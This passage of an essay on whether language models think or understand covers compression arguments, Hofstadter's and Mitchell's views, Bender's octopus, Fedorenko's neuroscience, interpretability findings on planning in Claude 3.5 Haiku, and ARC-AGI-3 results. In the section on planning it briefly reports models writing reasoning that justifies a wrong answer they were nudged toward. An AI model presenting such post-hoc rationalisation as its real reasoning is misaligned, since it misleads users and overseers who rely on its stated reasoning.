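where |p| is the length of p and K(x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. The first term covers what good articles have in common, and the second is the cost of picking out this one. Chatbots can discard the second part and supply fresh randomness, much as people add water to frozen orange juice concentrate.

A commenter answered that Chiang's "original picture" was the knowledge in the text rather than its exact words. That seems fair, since whichever analogy we use, a chatbot loses something important when it gets a date wrong but not when it reorders two sentences.

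So compression can support either side, depending on what a model keeps. The best-known argument that it must keep a good deal comes from the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, and *How LLM based chatbots work*, a forum discussion, presents it. Suppose a model has to predict the murderer's name at the end of a detective story it hasn't seen before. To do this reliably, it has to tell real clues from false ones and work out what the characters know.

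Predicting the murderer's name saves very few bits, however. With eight equally likely suspects, a model that has missed every clue needs log₂ 8 = 3 bits to encode the name, and one that has solved the case needs almost none. Three bits are a tiny fraction of what the rest of the novel takes. A model could therefore compress novels very well by mastering grammar and style while remaining very bad at solving murders. Training on enough novels still rewards it for solving them, but a good average score doesn't show whether it has learned to. We would have to test it on the endings of new stories.

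### Hofstadter's change of mind

Douglas Hofstadter, the subject of Somers's first article in print, also appears in the 2025 essay. Kharbach lists him and the neuroscientists Doris Tsao and Jonathan Cohen among those who think AI models may reveal something about how human intelligence works. Hofstadter had been a prominent critic of earlier language models. *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* transcribes part of a June 2023 interview in which he called it traumatic when "some of your most core beliefs about the world start collapsing."

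He had expected it to take hundreds of years for computers to come anywhere near the human mind. He was also surprised that language models are feed-forward, which means signals pass through the network in only one direction. He would never have thought that deep thinking could come from such a network. Readers of the transcript pointed out that each new token goes back into the model's input, which creates a loop of sorts.

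In *LLMs and self-referentiality* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson doesn't count that loop as self-reference. *Gödel, Escher, Bach* had taught him to expect that AI would depend on "strange loops," in which a system refers to itself. He now thinks this was wrong about intelligence, since nobody had to build self-reference into language models for them to discuss themselves. He says the old ideas that proved basically right were that intelligence is about prediction and prediction is about compression. This is close to Somers's view. Both men treat consciousness as a separate question, and Aaronson finds it as mysterious as ever.

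In June 2025 Hofstadter told Horgan (2025), in *Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza*, that he still thought strange loops, his theory of the self, explained consciousness, and that he was still very frightened of AI. The 2023 change was less sudden than it looked, because he had been voicing similar worries in private since at least 2014.

Hofstadter's change of mind deserves extra weight because he hated his new conclusion, so wishful thinking can't explain it. But he was reacting mainly to what the models could do, which was equally visible to people who thought the models understood nothing, and he didn't argue in the interview that compression amounts to understanding. His conversion is good evidence that language models could do more than an important theory of what intelligence requires would predict, but only weak evidence for Somers's definition.

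The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, Hofstadter's former student, was just as surprised by the progress but drew a different conclusion. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she says she would never have dreamed that training on human language and images could achieve so much, but she doubts that there is any single notion of real understanding. She says a model can write a coherent short story and then fail in weird ways when answering questions about it.

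## Do the objections defeat the argument?

Mitchell's doubt about a single notion of understanding resembles a complaint programmers made in an online forum discussion of Somers's essay. Their comments are only a sample of reactions, but they include serious objections to his definition of thinking and to the amount of text language models need.

### Stretching the word "thinking"

One reader said that people developed the word "thinking" to describe humans and, to a lesser extent, animals, and that applying it to anything that looks like thinking ignores that history. Others replied that we also judge people by what they say and do, so we have no stricter test for them. One compared the skeptics to people who watch a UFO cross the sky and complain that it isn't really flying.

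But we believe that strangers think partly because we know they have brains like ours and grew up much as we did, not only because of outward signs. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad adds in *A mortal, brainstorming with two superhuman LLMs* that before LLMs, humans had never met anything else that could converse even remotely as we do, so we evolved no protection against being fooled.

Somers has a better defense, because he says which kind of thinking he means and proposes a mechanism for it. Another reader pointed out that the brain controls breathing without our noticing and nobody calls that thinking, so it is unclear why other unconscious processing should count. Somers could answer that understanding a situation is useful for many purposes, while controlling breathing does one job. Someone who understands a set of pipes, for example, can predict what any of the valves will do.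 But this answer makes understanding a matter of degree, which readers wouldn't guess from the essay's title.

### Learning from too much text

Another reader proposed measuring intelligence by how impressive the output is relative to the input, including all the training data. For example, an art student who aces a hard calculus test is more impressive than a math student with the same score. Language models do badly by this measure. The psychologist Steven Pinker made a similar point in the wider debate. In *Will future deep learning models...*, he noted that GPT-3 needed half a trillion words, or about 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children get pretty good at language after three years.

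Some forum readers replied that people also learn from years of seeing and handling things, and that they inherit some of their learning through evolution. The first point is fair, but the second is weaker than it looks, because whatever a child inherits this way has to fit in a small genome.

Another reply was that a model smaller than its training data must have found patterns in the data. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters take up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, while half a trillion words take up roughly three terabytes. But an ordinary compression program would shrink the text by about three quarters, so a model's size is weak evidence of how deep its patterns are.

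The objection is about how efficiently models learn. A student who takes ten years to learn calculus still understands it at the end. But using so much training data makes understanding harder to test, because the data may already contain the answers.

### Can a fixed network plan or learn?

Newport praised Somers for looking at how the models work instead of making up a story to explain their behavior. He was criticizing the biologist Bret Weinstein for comparing a language model to a baby running little experiments. Newport answered that every word comes from the same unchanging network, which "doesn't plot or plan or learn." He agreed with Somers that such a network can contain a lot of understanding, so his objection would limit only the kind of thinking it does.

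There was already evidence against him on planning. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Single neurons are hard to interpret because they take part in many unrelated jobs, so the team approximated the network with one made of "features," patterns of activity that often correspond to something recognizable, such as the word "rabbit." They then traced which features affected which others on the way to the output.

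In one test, the model had to complete a couplet whose first line ended with "grab it." A review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes how features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line, which it ended with "rabbit." If it had improvised word by word, it would have started looking for a rhyme only near the end of that line. When the team suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit," and when they inserted "green," it wrote a line that led up to "green." The planned word therefore influenced the words before it.

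This was one small model, and *Language model mysteries revealed* notes that the methods capture only part of the computation. But *What's the plan?* (2026) reports similar planning circuits in other models. It also cites earlier experiments in which researchers nudged models toward a wrong answer, and the models often wrote reasoning that justified it. This suggests that they already favored the answer before writing the reasoning.

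So Newport is wrong that a deployed model can't plan, although planning a line of verse is a modest achievement. He is right that using a model doesn't change its network. But a fixed network can adapt to its input, as Chinchilla did when it compressed images. A coding agent that changes its approach after a failed test is also running little experiments in the ordinary sense.

The limits of a fixed network are still easy to find. A commenter on Slashdot's *'AI Can't Think'* asked GPT-5 to choose a word for a game of hangman. The model accepted some letters, rejected others and finally gave the answer as "wailm," which it had apparently made up as the guesses came in. Giving it somewhere private to write the word down would probably have fixed this. The failure is mostly one of memory, and a person with severe amnesia can still understand a conversation that they forget an hour later.

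### Parrots and octopuses

The linguist Emily Bender was criticizing language models long before Somers's essay, and she helped coin the phrase "stochastic parrot" in a 2021 paper. She mainly argues that a model trained only on text learns its form, which is the sequence of words, but not its meaning, which depends on what someone wants to communicate.

In 2020 she and Alexander Koller illustrated this with an octopus that taps an underwater cable between two people on separate islands. It learns the patterns in their messages well enough to impersonate one of them. Then a bear attacks the other, who asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus has never seen a stick or a bear, so it can't give useful advice.

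Bender can therefore accept that models write fluently. She thinks their fluency misleads us because we are used to finding a person behind every text. Slashdot quotes the phrase "our usual process of imagining a mind behind the text" from *The AI Con*, her book with the sociologist Alex Hanna.

In reply to *The issue of meaning in large language models (LLMs)*, a reader pointed out that humans wrote most of the training text. They were describing the world they lived in, so patterns in their words partly reflect patterns in that world. Models that accept images also have more information about the world than the octopus did. GPT-4o used a photograph to answer Max's question about the sprinkler, a milder version of the bear problem.

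Lindsey and colleagues provide evidence against the idea that models merely recombine words. When Haiku had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Dallas led to features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin." The team replaced the Texas features with California ones, and the answer changed to "Sacramento." The model was using an intermediate fact, that Dallas is in Texas, which the question didn't state. Anthropic also found that the proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as large in Haiku as in a smaller model. This means many of Haiku's features don't depend on the words of a particular language.

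None of this shows that Haiku wants to communicate anything, so it doesn't refute Bender's account of meaning. But Somers can accept that account, because his claim is about understanding, and we can understand a letter without wanting to tell anyone anything.

### Is language separate from thought?

Benjamin Riley, the founder of a consulting venture called Cognitive Resonance, published an essay in *The Verge* in November 2025, the same month as Somers's. He criticized technology executives who promise superhuman AI. He relied on work by the neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko, which also bears on Somers's argument.

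Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, review evidence that language and reasoning can be separated. Some people with severe aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage, can still do mathematics, reason about causes and work out what others believe. Zimmer (2024) gives the example of people with aphasia who see 123 become 321 and recognize that 456 should become 654. Brain scans of healthy people show that language areas are largely inactive during mathematics, logic and reading computer code. Conversely, people with some genetic disorders have nearly typical language but impaired reasoning.

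Noam Chomsky has rejected the conclusion, and Watumull argues in *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool* that language creates thoughts, which we then communicate mainly to ourselves.

Riley inferred that language models can't think, however large they get. Landymore quotes him in *Large Language Models Will Never Be Intelligent, Expert Says* as calling them tools that "emulate the communicative function of language." Riley thought AI might recombine our knowledge in interesting ways but would remain limited to the vocabulary of its training data.

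*The Larger Language Mistake* replies that Riley has misread the neuroscience. Fedorenko and colleagues write that language "reflects" human thought, and a reflection must preserve some of the structure of what it reflects. Text might therefore contain enough structure for a model to learn reasoning from it, even though the human brain handles language and reasoning in different places. The reply also points out that Einstein built on Mach, Maxwell and Lorentz, so recombining existing ideas may be a larger part of discovery than Riley allows.

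This seems right. Riley's evidence is about where the brain does its reasoning, and a network trained on language could develop something other than a language system. Fedorenko's own group has since found signs that it does. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, gave six models 46 tasks covering language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each problem came in two versions with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They estimated each neuron's importance as

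importance = (a₁ − a₂) × g,

where a₁ and a₂ are the neuron's activity on the two versions, and g is how much a small change in that activity would shift the model toward the right answer. A neuron gets a large score only if it responds to the difference between the versions and the answer depends on its response.

The top 0.1% of neurons for each task overlapped by an average of 12.9% between tasks in the same category and 3.0% between tasks in different categories. To check that these neurons mattered, the team gave them the activity they would have had on the other version of the problem. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% on other tasks in the same category and by 2.5% elsewhere. Interfering with the language neurons hardly affected reasoning, but it made the models' grammar worse. GPT-2, an older model that couldn't do the reasoning tasks, had separate neurons for language but not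 for the different kinds of reasoning.

The comparison with the brain is loose, because many of these tasks have never been tested on people in scanners. Even so, the study is strong evidence against Riley's inference. Training on text, and then some training to follow instructions, produced machinery for reasoning that is largely separate from the machinery for grammar.

Fedorenko has also changed her mind about what neural networks can do. In MIT News's *The cost of thinking* (November 2025), she said that until recently she had expected reasoning to remain out of their reach for a long time. Her group gave the same seven types of problem to people and to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Problems that took people longer also took the models more tokens. The written steps often contained errors or nonsense even when the answer was right, so the researchers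 suspect that the real computation isn't in language. If they are right, Somers's point that thinking needn't be an inner monologue applies even to models that seem to reason in words.

The neuroscience still gives Somers a reason for caution. People can speak well and reason badly, and the same could be true of a model. A model's fluency is therefore weak evidence of understanding.

### Uneven abilities

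Mitchell's main objection concerns this kind of evidence. In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026), she argues that AI models do extremely well until they fail, often unexpectedly. Her example comes from researchers at Apple, who added irrelevant details to simple arithmetic problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, since small kiwis still count. All the models the researchers tested did substantially worse on problems with such details.

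She also describes a network that was good at recognizing malignant skin lesions, partly because photographs of them were more likely to include a ruler. This is a problem for any definition of understanding based on prediction. The network predicted well on the photographs it was given, but what it had learned about rulers would be useless in a clinic that didn't use them. Somers needs to require predictions that still work when the situation changes, which is what the kiwi problems test.

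Somers's best reply is that failures like these show partial understanding, which people have too. A child may be able to add and still get confused by a word problem. Mitchell would answer that people who are good at one task tend to be good at similar tasks, and that we often can't assume this of AI models.

Apple's results are from 2025 or earlier, and models have become much better at unfamiliar problems since. ARC-AGI-3 tests this with game-like environments that have no instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. When it launched in March 2026, humans could solve every environment and the best models scored under 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%, according to ARC Prize's verification, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart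 But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

That run used a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard setup Astra scored 70.3%, and Mowshowitz, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), reports 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Astra's scores on the two setups differ by nearly 30 points, which suggests that performance still depends heavily on the software around the model. But memorized answers can't easily explain such a large improvement on a test that requires exploration. The claim that language models fail whenever a problem is new is now hard to defend, though they may still fail unexpectedly on familiar problems.

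They may also succeed in a different way from us. In *Human-like learning in reasoning models*, Botos, Kumar and colleagues compared a reasoning model with people who had played unfamiliar games in a brain scanner. According to Lynn's summary in *Learning to Play, Thinking Like Us* (2026), the model learned the games, and its internal activity resembled the players' brain activity in perception but not in planning.

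### A definition based on the brain

Whether that difference matters depends on how closely a model has to resemble a brain. In Nonzero's *Yes, AIs 'understand' things*, the journalist Robert Wright suggests that understanding means processing information with structures that do the same sort of work as the ones critical to understanding in the human brain. He thinks language models have some of these structures and lack others.

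Wright is answering the philosopher John Searle, who in 1980 imagined himself in a room with a rulebook for replying to Chinese messages. His replies convince Chinese speakers outside that he understands the language, but he doesn't. Searle concluded that a computer following a program has "only a syntax but no semantics," meaning that it manipulates symbols without connecting them to what they stand for.

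Wright replies that language models do have a kind of semantics, because they represent words as points in a space where distance reflects meaning. His simplified example has one axis for how deadly an animal is and another for how fast it is. A rattlesnake is at (8, 3), a scorpion at (5, 2) and a tiger at (10, 10), so the rattlesnake is about 3.2 units from the scorpion and 7.3 from the tiger. Real models use thousands of dimensions, and models that accept images can connect the word "apple" to a picture of an apple as well as to other words.

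Searle could reply that he could do all this arithmetic by hand, including the arithmetic for the pictures, and still not understand Chinese. Harnad thinks this is why the thought experiment works. If understanding were only computation, Searle would understand Chinese by carrying out the computation himself. Wright answers that this makes understanding depend on the experience of understanding, and that we have no way of knowing whether a computer has that experience, so he prefers a definition we can investigate.

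Wright's definition depends on unfinished brain science. We don't know which structures are critical to human understanding, or how similar an AI model's structures would have to be. An AI model that grasped a situation in a very different way might also fail Wright's test but pass Somers's, which requires only a compressed model that predicts well. That seems to be a reason to prefer Somers's definition, unless one thinks the human way of understanding is the only way.

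Both definitions leave out experience by design. They also leave out curiosity and caring about what happens, which Mitchell considers central to human intelligence. Max wanted to know which valve to turn because it was a hot day and the sprinkler was off, whereas GPT-4o could pick out the valve without wanting the sprinkler on.
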